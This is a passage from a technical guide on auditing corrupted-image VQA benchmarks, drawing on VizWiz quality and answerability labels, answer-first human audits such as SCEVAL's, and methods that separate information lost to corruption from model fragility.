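Models can also reduce how much people have to check. If several models answer an open-ended question correctly with the corrupted image but not without it, the evidence has very probably survived, and people can check other image-question pairs instead. They should start with the pairs on which all the models fail, because the models may share a weakness.

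## Labelling answerability and image quality, as VizWiz does

The blur limits in the last section are calculated estimates of when a question becomes unanswerable. The labels in VizWiz, the set of photographs and questions from blind people, come from people who tried to answer the questions from the photographs, many of which are blurred or badly framed.

### Where the photographs and questions come from

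*VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a dataset built from the VizWiz phone app, released in 2011. A blind person took a photograph, recorded a spoken question about it and received an answer from a sighted person. Over four years, 11,045 people asked 72,205 questions, such as "What type of soup is this?" and "When is the expiration date?" They could not check whether the picture was sharp or showed what they were asking about.

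The published dataset has 31,173 questions, all from people who had agreed to share them. Gurari and colleagues first removed photographs that might identify someone. These included 578 poor-quality images in which they suspected image processing could reveal private details, so the public set probably has slightly fewer bad photographs than the app received.

### From ten answers to one label

Ten crowd workers answered each question with a short phrase. They were instructed to reply "unsuitable image" if the photograph was too poor, for instance all black or too blurry, and "unanswerable" if the image did not contain the answer. A question counts as unanswerable if at least half of the workers gave one of these replies, which happened for 28.6 per cent of questions.

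The evaluator applies the VQA rule described earlier to the individual answers, so a model's score can conflict with the answerability label. Suppose four workers reply "chicken soup", three "unanswerable" and three "unsuitable image". The question is labelled unanswerable because six of the ten workers could not answer it. But if the evaluator treats the two kinds of refusal as different answers, a model gets 100 per cent for "chicken soup" and only 90 per cent for "unanswerable".

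Workers often disagreed, or at least worded their answers differently. When Gurari and colleagues scored each worker's answer against the other nine, the workers averaged 75 per cent.

Some questions are unlikely to have an answer whatever the photograph looks like. Questions about expiry dates, for example, probably go unanswered more often than questions about colour, because the date is small and appears on only one side of the package. Gurari and colleagues trained simple models to predict which questions were unanswerable and measured their average precision. Random guessing would score about 0.29. A model that received only the question reached 0.49, one that received only the image 0.64, and one that received both 0.72.

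### Quality flaws and recognisability

In *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*, Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020) added quality labels to 39,181 VizWiz images. According to *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind* (2020), 6,339 of these images came without a question.

Each worker described the image in one sentence, or clicked a button to report that its quality was too poor to recognise the content. The worker then ticked every flaw that applied: blur, too bright, too dark, an obstruction such as a finger over the lens, poor framing that cut off part of a necessary item, or a need for rotation. "Other" and "none" were also available, and workers could zoom in and turn the image. Five workers judged each image, and a label counted if at least two chose it.

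| Label | Share of all images | Share of these that were unrecognisable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 3.9% |
| Poor framing | 55.6% | 18.9% |
| Blur | 41.0% | 25.5% |
| Needs rotation | 17.5% | 8.3% |
| Too dark | 5.6% | 47.3% |
| Too bright | 5.3% | 40.5% |
| Obstruction | 3.6% | 47.5% |
| Other | 0.8% | 78.2% |

Overall, 14.8 per cent of the images were unrecognisable. Three quarters of the blurred images were still recognisable. Dark, overexposed and obstructed images were unrecognisable much more often, but they were rare.

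The table also shows that the workers disagreed about some images. "None" and "poor framing" add up to 104 per cent, so at least 4 per cent of the images have both labels. This can happen when two workers see no flaw and three think the photograph cuts something off.

Two votes out of five is a low threshold. Suppose each worker independently has a 10 per cent chance of clicking the "unrecognisable" button for an image that most people would recognise. At least two of the five would click it for 8 per cent of such images, but at least three for only 0.9 per cent.

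Automatic quality ratings could not replace the workers' labels. Chiu and colleagues tested five programs that rate an image without a clean original, and the ratings of recognisable and unrecognisable images overlapped heavily. The researchers suggest two possible reasons: several of the programs had been trained on artificial distortions, which differ from the flaws of real photographs, and an image with a low rating may still have recognisable content.

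### Recognisable images with unanswerable questions

Chiu and colleagues report that 28.7 per cent of questions were unanswerable, and 58.7 per cent were when the image was unrecognisable. Together with the overall share of unrecognisable images, these figures give the following breakdown of 100 questions.

| | Answerable | Unanswerable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognisable image | 65.2 | 20.0 | 85.2 |
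| Unrecognisable image | 6.1 | 8.7 | 14.8 |
| Total | 71.3 | 28.7 | 100 |

Anyone who used recognisability to judge answerability would therefore misjudge 26 of every 100 questions. Most of these would be unanswerable questions about recognisable images.

Individual flaws are also a poor guide to answerability. About 52 per cent of the images were not labelled "none" and so count as flawed. If images with and without questions have flaws equally often, at least 23 of every 100 questions are answerable but come with a flawed image, even if every unanswerable question also has one. At least 44 per cent of the questions with flawed images are therefore answerable.

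An unrecognisable image can still show enough to answer a question that needs little detail, such as "What color is this?" When Chiu and colleagues trained one of their models, they relabelled such images as "recognisable" so that each question belonged to only one category. This discarded the evidence that a very poor photograph can be good enough for an easy question.

Chiu and colleagues attribute the recognisable images with unanswerable questions to content of interest missing from the picture. For instance, a sharp photograph of the front of a milk carton does not show a date printed on the top. But missing content is unlikely to explain all 20 cases. A worker can describe a blurred photograph as "a tin of soup on a table" without being able to read the flavour. The image is recognisable and the label is in view, but blur has made the flavour unreadable.

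The original answers support this. For 28 per cent of the images, at least two of the ten workers called the image unsuitable, almost twice the share that Chiu and colleagues found unrecognisable. Two votes are easier to reach among ten workers than five, but the difference is also consistent with many questions needing more detail than a caption does.

A question can be unanswerable for several reasons:

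- blur, darkness or glare hides a detail that is in view;
- a finger or another object covers it;
- it is outside the frame or on the far side of the object;
- no photograph of the scene could settle the question;
- the question is unclear, for instance because the recording started too late.

VizWiz workers had only two replies to cover all of these cases. Someone repairing a corrupted benchmark needs a finer distinction, because blur, noise or simulated weather can cause only the first two cases.

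### Medicine packages

A legible image may still lack the information needed to answer a question. Davis, Xie and Gurari (2020), in *Quality of images showing medication packaging from individuals with vision impairments*, examined 265 VizWiz images and found that 46 per cent were legible and 40 per cent made clear what information the person wanted, but only 5 per cent contained enough information to answer definitively. At most about one in nine of the legible images therefore contained enough information. For example, a photograph may show the brand name clearly when the person wants the dose, which is printed on the back of the box.

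The 5 per cent is not the share of answerable questions, because 134 of the images came without a question. The coding seems reliable. Two people working independently agreed in 85 to 95 per cent of cases, according to an earlier summary of the study, *Challenges for Blind and Vision Impaired Users of a Visual Question Answering Tool* (2019).

### Captions for products that people can identify

Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026) used VizWiz in *It's trained by non-disabled people* to test VLMs on flawed photographs that still contained the answer. They selected 1,859 images of single packaged products. In 729 of them, at least four of Chiu and colleagues' five workers had seen no flaws, and in the other 1,130 at least four had reported a flaw.

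Four researchers recorded the product, brand and variety in each image, such as "kidney beans", "Great Value" and "light red". A second researcher checked every record, and the team dropped any image whose product they could not identify. They then graded 7,436 captions from four VLMs by hand, without knowing which model had produced each one. The table shows the percentage of captions that got the product, brand and variety all right.

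| Flaws | Images | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5 | 95.7 | 86.1 | 86.8 |
| Blur | 143 | 78.3 | 79.0 | 49.7 | 51.7 |
| Framing | 250 | 83.6 | 76.4 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
| Rotation | 55 | 89.1 | 87.3 | 70.9 | 34.5 |
| Blur and framing | 242 | 71.1 | 67.8 | 36.4 | 35.5 |
| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3 | 66.7 | 36.0 | 18.7 |
| Framing and rotation | 146 | 77.4 | 70.5 | 47.3 | 28.1 |
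| All three | 132 | 63.6 | 65.2 | 27.3 | 15.9 |

These models are old, but the design is still useful. Because people had identified every product, model fragility probably caused most of the errors. The main reason for doubt is that the researchers could read the crowd workers' captions and search the web for pictures of the product. If they recognised a box by its colours, they may have recorded a flavour that nobody could read in the photograph.

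Rotation gives the clearest evidence of fragility, because turning a photograph by 90 degrees removes almost no detail. Molmo's score fell from 86.8 per cent on unflawed images to 34.5 per cent on rotated ones. There were only 55 rotated photographs, but the drop is far too large to be chance. The flaw is also common. *ROSA* (2025) reports that nearly 20 per cent of the images in a subset of VizWiz questions that require reading contained wrongly oriented text.

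The rows of the table compare different photographs of different products, so some of the gaps may come from products that are harder to recognise. Garg and colleagues do describe two nearly matching photographs of a box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, both blurred and turned by 90 degrees. All four models failed when half of the "M" was outside the frame, and three succeeded when the whole letter was visible.

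### VizWiz as a pattern for corrupted benchmarks

VizWiz's separate labels for quality, recognisability and answerability are worth copying, because the breakdown of 100 questions shows that none can replace another. Its list of flaws can also reveal gaps in the usual corruptions. Poor framing was the most common flaw in VizWiz, yet none of the 15 main ImageNet-C corruptions crops or rotates the image. A benchmark for phone users should include crops and rotations, with a check on whether each crop has removed the object needed for the task.

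Benchmark designers should not copy VizWiz's share of unanswerable questions. People asked the VizWiz questions without seeing the picture, whereas the questions in most VQA benchmarks came from people or software with access to a good image. Nearly all of the questions in those benchmarks should be answerable before corruption, and the share that remains answerable afterwards depends on the type of corruption and its severity.

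VizWiz's greatest weakness as a template for a corruption benchmark is that it has no clean version of each photograph. If a product label is unreadable, nobody can check what was written on it or whether a sharper picture would have answered the question. Someone who builds a benchmark by corrupting clean images can label answerability on both versions, and a change from "answerable" to "unanswerable" then shows that the corruption removed the answer.

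Flaws in real photographs also tend to occur together, which makes it hard to measure the effect of each one. Figures from Chiu and colleagues imply that blurred images were badly framed about 16 percentage points more often than other images. Some photographs were both too dark and too bright because the phone's flash had lit one spot in a dark room. Garg and colleagues allowed for such combinations in a statistical model and found that a second flaw added less damage than the first. A synthetic benchmark can test this directly by blurring one copy of a photograph, cropping another, and doing both to a third.

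The VizWiz labels do not record how severe a flaw is. An image with five votes for "blur" has blur that is easy to notice, but as Garg and colleagues point out, it is not necessarily blurrier than an image with two votes. When a benchmark is made by corrupting images, the exact severity setting is known.

Disagreement between workers will affect any benchmark that relies on human labels. When two of the five workers could not recognise an image, Chiu and colleagues counted it as unrecognisable, but Garg and colleagues' selection rule accepted it as recognisable. Benchmark makers should therefore publish the number of votes for each label so others can apply a different threshold.

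### A label set for corrupted images

The labels should describe the particular detail that a question needs. *RxScribe Bench* (2026), a test of how well VLMs read Indian prescriptions, labels each field of a prescription "clear", "partial", "blur" or "not visible". A model that fills in a "not visible" field has fabricated the value, while one that leaves a "partial" or "blur" field blank has missed a value that the annotators judged recoverable. Two annotators labelled every image and agreed in 96 per cent of cases.

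A corrupted VQA benchmark could combine these legibility labels with VizWiz's labels. The record below is for the kitchen photograph from the last section, with invented votes from five people for each version of the image. The next section describes how to collect such votes without letting the clean image influence them.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Corruption | Gaussian blur, severity 3 (σ = 3 pixels) |
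| Flaws in the clean image | None (5 of 5) |
| Corrupted image recognisable | Yes (5 of 5 described a kitchen) |
| Question | What does the label say? |
| Gold answer | Coffee |
| Evidence needed | Label on the jar, letters 12 pixels tall |
| Legibility after corruption | Not readable |
| Answerable from the clean image | Yes (5 of 5 typed "coffee") |
| Answerable from the corrupted image | No (4 "cannot tell", 1 "tea") |
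| Reason | In view, but hidden by blur |

The first three fields describe the image, so the benchmark maker needs to fill them in only once per image. They would stay the same for the question "What room is this?", but that question would still be answerable. The record includes the typed answers because people can be confident and wrong, as they can with text and counts.

The reason field needs an entry only when a question is unanswerable. If the reason is "hidden by blur", a scorer could accept "I cannot tell" from a model, while "unclear question" would be grounds for removing the question from the clean test as well.

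## Having people check the corrupted items

People's votes on whether an image still supports its gold answer depend on what they already know. Someone who has just read that the jar holds coffee may make out "Coffee" in a smudge they couldn't otherwise read. *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (2020) describes an older check with this weakness, in which people had to know the original picture's class to judge whether the altered picture still showed it.

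A more reliable audit collects each person's answer before revealing the gold answer. Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) audited part of their benchmark, SCEVAL, this way in *Modality Fault Lines*. SCEVAL has 273 multiple-choice questions about images and short videos with sound, taken from three existing tests. The questions concern social situations, events, and reasoning that combines text, pictures and sound. Kang and colleagues corrupt the text, pictures and sound separately or in combination, using seven visual corruptions at severities numbered 10, 30, 50 and 70.

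### Answer first, gold answer second

The audit has a fixed order.

1. The annotator sees a corrupted item with its question, but neither the clean version nor the gold answer.
2. She answers, and from then on she cannot change her answer.
3. She sees the gold answer and judges whether the corrupted item still supports it.
4. She never sees another version of the same item.

*RITE* (2026), a test of how shopping agents cope with faulty tools, used the same order when people checked its automatic labels. It treats the locked answers as the main result because what people see afterwards may influence their judgment.

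In SCEVAL, under the most harmful visual corruption, people chose the gold answer for 87.3 per cent of 228 items, but accepted it as valid for 92.4 per cent after seeing it. This gap of 5.1 points compares with 2.6 on clean items (96.7 and 99.3 per cent) and 8.6 when text, picture and sound were all corrupted. Part of the gap is harmless, because people sometimes overlook evidence and recognise it once they know what to look for. The rest may arise because seeing the gold answer persuades people to accept it. Benchmark makers should publish both figures and ask anyone who changes their mind to point to the evidence in the image.

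### Three verdicts

Each audited item gets one of three verdicts. The examples come from the kitchen photograph.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example | Use in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold preserved | People can answer, and the gold answer is still defensible | "What room is this?" under blur | Main robustness score |
| Stress only | The image is interpretable but does not support the gold answer | "How many cups are there?" after two pairs have merged | Separate stress test |
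| Uninterpretable | People cannot make out the content | Any question about an almost black picture | None |

A check of image quality alone would miss the "stress only" items, since the blurred kitchen still looks like a kitchen. Recording whether people gave a different answer or replied "cannot tell" is useful because both lead to a "stress only" verdict, but only "cannot tell" shows that they noticed the loss of detail.

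### What SCEVAL's annotators rejected

Kang and colleagues checked interpretability and answer preservation separately. Annotators judged the interpretability of all 12,188 corrupted visual items and kept 10,135, or 83.2 per cent. The answer-first audit, which tested answer preservation, covered only a sample. Annotators have therefore confirmed that people can make out the content of the items behind SCEVAL's main scores, but most of those items have not been checked for whether the corruption preserved the gold answer.

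The table shows the percentage of items that annotators rejected as uninterpretable.

| Corruption | Setting at severity 70 | Severity 10 | Severity 30 | Severity 50 | Severity 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 70% of the picture covered | 7.8 | 32.7 | 64.9 | 82.7 |
| Darkening | Brightness × 0.3 | 3.2 | 7.2 | 20.9 | 51.6 |
| Motion blur | Length 35 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 11.2 |
| Defocus blur | Radius 13 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 8.7 |
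| Overexposure | Brightness × 2 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 8.3 |
| Noise | σ = 90 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Low resolution | Width × 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The rate for low resolution is four of 277 examples at every severity. Kang and colleagues dropped four of the 277 examples from the benchmark altogether, so the rate probably reflects those four examples and not the resolution. Annotators therefore seem to have accepted every low-resolution version of the remaining 273.

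These low rates do not apply to questions about text or counting. A viewer can usually follow a conversation or recognise an event in a picture shrunk to 30 per cent of its original width, but letters 12 pixels tall shrink to fewer than 4 pixels, too few to separate the strokes of an e. If the defocus radius is in pixels, the earlier formula implies that severity 70 erases the strokes of letters up to about 50 pixels tall, yet annotators still accepted 91 per cent of images at that severity.

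Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, took the opposite view of low resolution when they built a benchmark of documents, charts and tables. They left out pixelation because it made characters unrecognisable at moderate severity, so testing with it would mostly have measured lost text. In their pilot study, it lowered accuracy more than any of the 17 other corruptions.

### How far the annotators agreed

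Two annotators judged whether each of SCEVAL's 19,944 corrupted visual and audio items was interpretable. They agreed on 88.7 per cent, and a senior annotator settled the rest. In a smaller sample of 171 items, two annotators agreed on whether the answer was preserved for 90.6 per cent. When three annotators repeated the audit, all three agreed on 86.9 per cent of 168 items when judging whether people could answer, and on 91.7 per cent of 121 items when judging whether the gold answer was still valid.

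Raw agreement looks high whenever most items get the same verdict. Two people who each accept 80 per cent of items at random will agree on 68 per cent of them (0.8² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.78 for interpretability, which seems too high. With 80.5 per cent of items kept and 88.7 per cent agreement, kappa would be between about 0.5 and 0.7, depending on how the senior annotator settled the disagreements. Researchers can prevent such doubts by reporting how many items both annotators accepted, how many both rejected and how many they disagreed on.

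### Choosing and testing the judges

People who built a benchmark are poorly placed to check its corrupted items, because they already know the clean images and the answers. Kang and colleagues hired an outside professional team, tested the instructions on 30 examples, and then rechecked a random tenth of the team's decisions and every example it had rejected. One of the two annotators for *TWIST* (2026), a test of conversational memory, was the benchmark's author, which is easier to defend because both annotators worked without seeing the gold labels.

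Candidates should pass a test before they start checking items. *SnapBench* (2026), a benchmark for searching with phone photographs, required 90 per cent accuracy on 3,000 practice items, and reviewers later rechecked 20 to 30 per cent of the work. That much practice makes sense for its 34,000 judgements, but for an audit of a few hundred items, a test of 30 or 40 items with known answers would be enough to exclude careless workers.

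Some of the known items should have wrong gold answers, because otherwise an annotator who accepts everything would pass. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026), allowing for the errors that one annotator had missed raised the estimated share of wrong labels from 41 to 57 per cent in part of ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult photographs.

Three judges per item are a reasonable minimum. If each judge independently has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, a majority vote is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time with three judges and 0.9 per cent with five. Adding judges will not correct an error that they all make, such as counting two merged cups as one.

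Items near the limit of legibility should have five judges, because three may not all agree. In *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (2023), three people compared pairs of altered words and chose among four labels. All three agreed on only 49.1 per cent of the pairs, although at least two agreed on 92.7 per cent.

One careful person who labels everything twice cannot replace several judges, because that person's two sets of labels would understate how much people disagree. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), five annotators rated the same pictures again after five months. Their new ratings correlated with their old ones at 0.788, while different people's ratings correlated at only 0.673.

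Annotators also have to work separately. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of automatic judges for edited images, gave a second annotator 60 of the first annotator's 180 items, renumbered, and told the two not to discuss them until both had finished.

### Screen, zoom and time

Shrinking an image to fit the annotator's screen can remove further detail. For example, fitting a 2,048-pixel-wide Cityscapes frame onto a 1,366-pixel-wide laptop screen shrinks 12-pixel letters to 8 pixels. A model given the original file has all of its pixels, so the annotation software should open each image at full size or larger and let people zoom in.

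What people can see in a dark image also depends on the brightness of the screen and the room, so SCEVAL's 51.6 per cent for darkening might differ on other equipment. In *ManipShield* (2025), a study in which people marked manipulated parts of images, annotators used a colour-calibrated 3,840 by 2,160 pixel monitor, which is hard to arrange for workers at home. An easier precaution is to begin each session with a chart of dark grey patches and ask workers which ones they can tell apart.

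Annotators need unlimited time if the audit is meant to show that a corruption has removed the evidence. A two-second limit would measure what people notice at a glance, which suits a study of drivers but would wrongly mark small, legible details as lost. Recording the time still helps identify people who click through without looking.

People should be able to brighten the image or raise its contrast only after they have locked in an answer. If someone succeeds only with these adjustments, the detail is still in the file but was invisible at normal settings, and the item needs a separate label.

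### How many items to check

For a random sample of n items, of which a share p are valid, the 95 per cent margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

If people check 200 items and find 92 per cent valid, the 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 200) = 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points, so the true share probably lies between 88 and 96 per cent. Halving the margin takes four times as many items: it is 7.5 points with 50 items and 1.9 with 800. Even if all 200 items are valid, up to about 1.5 per cent of the unchecked items could still be invalid.

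Comparing corruptions requires larger samples, because with 200 items for each of two corruptions, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 5 percentage points. In SCEVAL, 95.1 per cent of gold answers survived the worst audio corruption and 92.4 per cent survived the worst visual one, a difference that could be due to chance.

The 200 items must also all come from the group that the result describes. Spreading them over 75 combinations of corruption and severity leaves fewer than three for each. If only 20 are counting questions, the margin for counting is about 12 points. Asking ten questions about each of 20 photographs also gives less information than asking one question about each of 200, because corruption that makes one question about a photograph unanswerable often does the same to others.

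Three people who spend 30 seconds on each of 200 items need five hours in total, so checking 75 combinations of corruption and severity would take 375 hours. A benchmark maker can save time by checking severity 3 first. If people can still find nearly every answer in images blurred at severity 3, severities 1 and 2 need little checking. If they can find almost none, the benchmark maker can put severities 4 and 5 in the stress test without checking them. This does not work for elastic transformation, which sometimes changes images less at a higher severity.

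People can check every item when the question is quick to answer, as with SCEVAL's "Can you make out what this shows?" Software can also remove easy cases first. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which alters generated images step by step, used automatic scores to reduce about 18,000 images to 2,700. Two people then labelled each of these as showing the class, part of it or neither. The scores measured how well the whole image matched the name of its class, so this filter would not detect an unreadable label on a jar.

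Items that every model fails are a good place to look for invalid answers. Guo found wrong labels on 61 per cent of the ImageNet photographs that all 66 classifiers misclassified, compared with 11.1 per cent of all photographs. Because such items are worse than average, adding them to the random sample used to estimate the overall rate would inflate the estimate.

As with boxes and text, the audit needs clean copies, because some gold answers are doubtful even before the images are corrupted. Guo reports that for 20 per cent of the questions about numbers in VQAv2, fewer than half of the ten annotators gave the official answer.

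### Remembered images

An annotator who has seen a sharp photograph of a kitchen with seven cups will see seven cups in the blurred version. Each annotator must therefore see only one version of a photograph, even if the questions differ, because someone who saw the sharp version for "What room is this?" may also remember the cups. Practice items should come from other photographs.

Because each person sees only one version of each photograph, the audit needs at least as many people as there are versions. Suppose it compares clean copies of 200 photographs with five severities of blur. Six people who each see all 200 photographs once can judge every version once, and software can rotate the versions so that each person sees a mixture of severities. Three judgements per version take 18 people.

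Kang and colleagues applied the rule to the answer-first audit but describe no such separation for interpretability. The team that had verified the clean examples also judged about 44 visually corrupted versions of each. Some judges may already have known what a dark or heavily covered picture showed, so the 83.2 per cent could be somewhat too high.

### Answers guessed from context

People can also choose the gold answer without seeing the evidence. Having a second group answer the same questions without the image shows how often this happens. If most of that group answers an item correctly, the item belongs in a separate set, as do questions that models can answer without the image.

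Kang and colleagues ran this kind of control on models. The 14 models scored 28 to 38 per cent when given only the question and options, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four. They scored 49 to 72 per cent when only the pictures were removed. Text and sound are evidently enough to answer many of SCEVAL's questions, probably for people too. A "gold preserved" verdict on a blurred SCEVAL item therefore means that the item as a whole still supports the answer, possibly through the soundtrack.

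An annotator may guess "coffee" because the jar stands beside a kettle, without reading the label. Asking the question with the whole image removed does not detect guesses based on the rest of the scene. The benchmark maker can detect them by painting over the label on the clean photograph and showing the result to another group. If that group also answers "coffee", the question can be answered without reading the label.

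Annotators should be able to reply "cannot tell", so that lucky guesses do not count as answers. The software can then prompt them for their best guess and record it separately.

### Filtering leaves easier items

As with flagged boxes, removing invalid items tends to leave the easier ones. At severity 70, SCEVAL's annotators rejected 82.7 per cent of the covered pictures, which left about 144 of 831. Gemini 3 Flash scored 80.3 per cent on those, only 0.7 points below its score on all the clean examples, even though 70 per cent of each picture was covered. Under noise, where annotators kept nearly everything, its score fell by 13 points.

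Kang and colleagues think this filtering is the most plausible reason some models seemed to improve under corruption. They treat the results for occlusion and darkening at severity 70 as lower bounds on the damage.

Scoring a model only on the items that remain valid after corruption can make a loss in accuracy look like a gain. Suppose a model scores 90 per cent on a benchmark's 50 easy items and 70 per cent on its 50 hard ones when they are clean, for an overall score of 80 per cent. A corruption then leaves 45 easy items and 5 hard ones valid, and the model scores 84 per cent on the corrupted versions of these 50. That is 4 points above its score on the full clean set, but 4 points below the 88 per cent it would score on the clean versions of the same 50 items.

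Using the same items for both scores makes them comparable, but the hard items remain missing, so the result applies only to questions that people can still answer after the corruption. Every score should therefore appear next to the share of items removed for each type of question. For example, *TWIST* reports that 36 of the 39 items dropped from its 200 candidates were in one category, "contradicting", which shows that the final test is weaker in that category.

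### Boxes and masks

For detection and segmentation, annotators draw instead of answering questions. Each annotator boxes the objects or paints the regions she can identify in the corrupted image, and the software locks her drawing before showing her the inherited labels. She then gives one of the three verdicts for every object or region. ACDC's annotators followed a similar order, labelling the bad photograph before consulting a clear one. A sample of 200 objects should come from close to 200 photographs, for the same reason as with questions. The entry test needs a threshold that suits the size of the objects. *ManipShield* admitted only candidates whose regions matched an expert's with an IoU above 0.7 on 50 images. For distant pedestrians, this threshold would exclude careful annotators whose boxes are only two pixels off.

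## Separating lost information from model fragility in the scores

mPC and rPC measure how much of its score a model keeps on corrupted images, but they cannot show why it lost the rest. Suppose a detector finds 80 of 100 objects in clean photographs and 40 in corrupted ones. Its rPC is 50 per cent if the corruption has hidden half of the objects it used to find. It is also 50 per cent if all 100 objects are still visible and the detector now overlooks 60 of them instead of 20. Better training would help a great deal if the objects are visible and hardly at all if they are gone.

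Michaelis and colleagues ask researchers to report mPC, rPC and the clean score together. They argue that this separates gains due to better performance on clean images from gains due to better generalisation to corrupted ones. This separation helps explain why one model beats another, but neither kind of gain measures how much evidence the corrupted images still contain.

rPC can also rise when a model gets worse. When they trained a detector only on COCO photographs repainted in the style of artworks, its rPC was 65.6 per cent, compared with 50.2 for the same detector trained on ordinary photographs. Yet it scored lower on both clean images (21.5 against 36.3) and corrupted ones (14.1 against 18.2). It kept a larger share of its score mainly because it had less to lose.

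### The best possible accuracy

A model receives only the corrupted image, so it cannot recover information about the label that the corruption has removed. Information theory states this as the data processing inequality. If Y is the label, X the clean image and X′ the corrupted one, then

I(Y; X′) ≤ I(Y; X),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The same limit applies to everything computed from X′, including a sharpened copy of the image and a model's answer.

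Every corruption therefore sets a best possible accuracy. To reach it, a model would have to choose the most probable label for each corrupted image:

best possible accuracy = average of the highest P(Y | X′).

Suppose blur makes the last digit of a bus number look the same whether it is a 3 or an 8, and 60 per cent of these numbers in the test end in 8. The best strategy is to always answer 8, which limits accuracy to 60 per cent. This limit counts correct guesses, so it can be well above the share of labels that are still valid.

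Researchers rarely know the best possible accuracy on corrupted images, because they would need the probability of every label for each image, and a test set contains each photograph only once. They can know it when they choose the labels at random. For example, if they print random digits and a corruption makes all ten look identical, the best possible accuracy is 10 per cent. For ordinary photographs, they can only set limits on it or estimate how much of a model's drop in accuracy comes from lost information. There are four practical ways to do this.

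### Scoring only the valid items

The most direct method is to score the model only on items that people can still answer. If an audit has covered every item, the benchmark maker can compare the clean and corrupted scores on the valid ones. If it has covered only a sample, a correction gives an estimate:

accuracy on valid items = (observed accuracy − (1 − v) × g) / v,

where v is the share of items that are valid and g is the model's accuracy on the others.

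Suppose a model scores 80 per cent on clean four-option questions and 62 per cent on corrupted ones. Suppose also that 85 per cent of the corrupted questions are valid according to the audit, and that the model guesses on the rest, so g is 25 per cent. Its accuracy on the valid questions is (0.62 − 0.15 × 0.25) / 0.85, or 68.5 per cent. That is a drop of 11.5 points, compared with 18 on the whole test.

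Of the 18 points lost, invalid items account for 0.15 × (80 − 25), or 8.25 points, and valid items for 0.85 × 11.5, or about 9.75. In this example, slightly more than half of the loss comes from model fragility.

The calculation assumes that the model's clean accuracy was the same on the items that corruption left valid and the items it invalidated. That will often be wrong, because corruption tends to invalidate questions about small details, which are also harder on clean images. If the model's clean accuracy was 84 per cent on the valid items and 57 per cent on the others, its overall clean accuracy would still be 80 per cent, but the drop on valid items would be 15.5 points. The simple correction would then understate fragility. A benchmark maker who audits a sample can avoid this assumption by also calculating the clean score on the items that people judged valid.

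The result is also sensitive to v and g. If an audit of 200 items finds 85 per cent valid, the margin of error is about 5 points. The table shows the effect of changing one value at a time.

| Share valid | Accuracy on invalid items | Accuracy on valid items | Drop from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 25% | 68.5% | 11.5 points |
| 80% | 25% | 71.3% | 8.7 points |
| 90% | 25% | 66.1% | 13.9 points |
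| 85% | 0% | 72.9% | 7.1 points |
| 85% | 40% | 65.9% | 14.1 points |

Results on SCEVAL, the benchmark of questions with pictures and sound, suggest that it can be wrong to assume models guess at chance on invalid items. The worst visual corruption appears to be noise at severity 70, which lowered the average accuracy of 14 models from 73.8 to 62.4 per cent. People accepted the gold answer for 92.4 per cent of the audited items. With g at 25 per cent, the correction predicts that accuracy on valid items, those that kept their gold answer, would drop by 8.3 points, but Kang and colleagues measured a drop of 10.97.

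The figures agree if the models answered about 57 per cent of the invalid items correctly. That is plausible, because they scored 49 to 72 per cent with the pictures removed, evidently by using the text and sound. The comparison is rough, since the averages may not cover exactly the same items, but it shows why g should be measured with the relevant evidence removed whenever possible.

The correction does not work for detection, because AP has no fixed guessing rate. The benchmark maker can instead flag the invalid boxes and calculate clean and corrupted AP on the remaining objects.

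### Subtracting the human drop

People also make more mistakes on corrupted images, even when the answer is still there. Kang and colleagues allow for this by measuring how much accuracy models and people lose on the same items and subtracting the human loss from the model loss. They call the result the excess drop. The table shows the worst corruption of the pictures alone and the worst combinations with text and sound, using only items that kept their gold answer.

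| What they corrupted | Models' drop | People's drop | Excess drop (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 10.97 | 2.20 | 8.77 (7.2 to 10.2) |
| Text and pictures | 12.00 | 3.20 | 8.80 (7.2 to 10.4) |
| Text, pictures and sound | 15.50 | 4.60 | 10.90 (9.0 to 12.8) |

Corrupting the text as well as the pictures lowered the scores of models and people by about one more point each, so the difference between their losses hardly changed. This suggests that the combination made the task harder for both without exposing much more model fragility.

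The drop in human accuracy depends heavily on which items the researchers keep. Across all the items audited for the worst visual corruption, human accuracy fell from 96.7 to 87.3 per cent, a drop of 9.4 points, compared with 2.2 on the items they kept. The models' average drop of 11.4 points would then exceed the human drop by only 2 points.

The two human figures are consistent if people answered almost none of the invalid items correctly. The audit's design makes this likely, because someone who has just chosen the gold answer will rarely then reject it. Selecting valid items this way therefore removes most human errors and makes the drop in human scores look small. A fairer design would have one group decide which items are valid and another supply the human scores.

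Subtracting the human drop from the model's drop can also understate fragility when people start from a higher score. Suppose a corruption removes the evidence needed to answer a tenth of the questions in a four-option test, and both people and the model guess on those questions. A person who scored 97 per cent loses 7.2 points, while a model that scored 74 per cent loses 4.9. The excess drop is −2.3 points, so the method would miss up to 2.3 points of real fragility.

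Dividing each drop by the amount the clean score exceeds chance avoids this problem. In the example, both losses become 10 per cent. Under SCEVAL's worst visual corruption, people lost about 3 per cent and the models about 22 per cent, calculated from the overall clean scores, so the gap remains large.

### Comparing people and models at every strength

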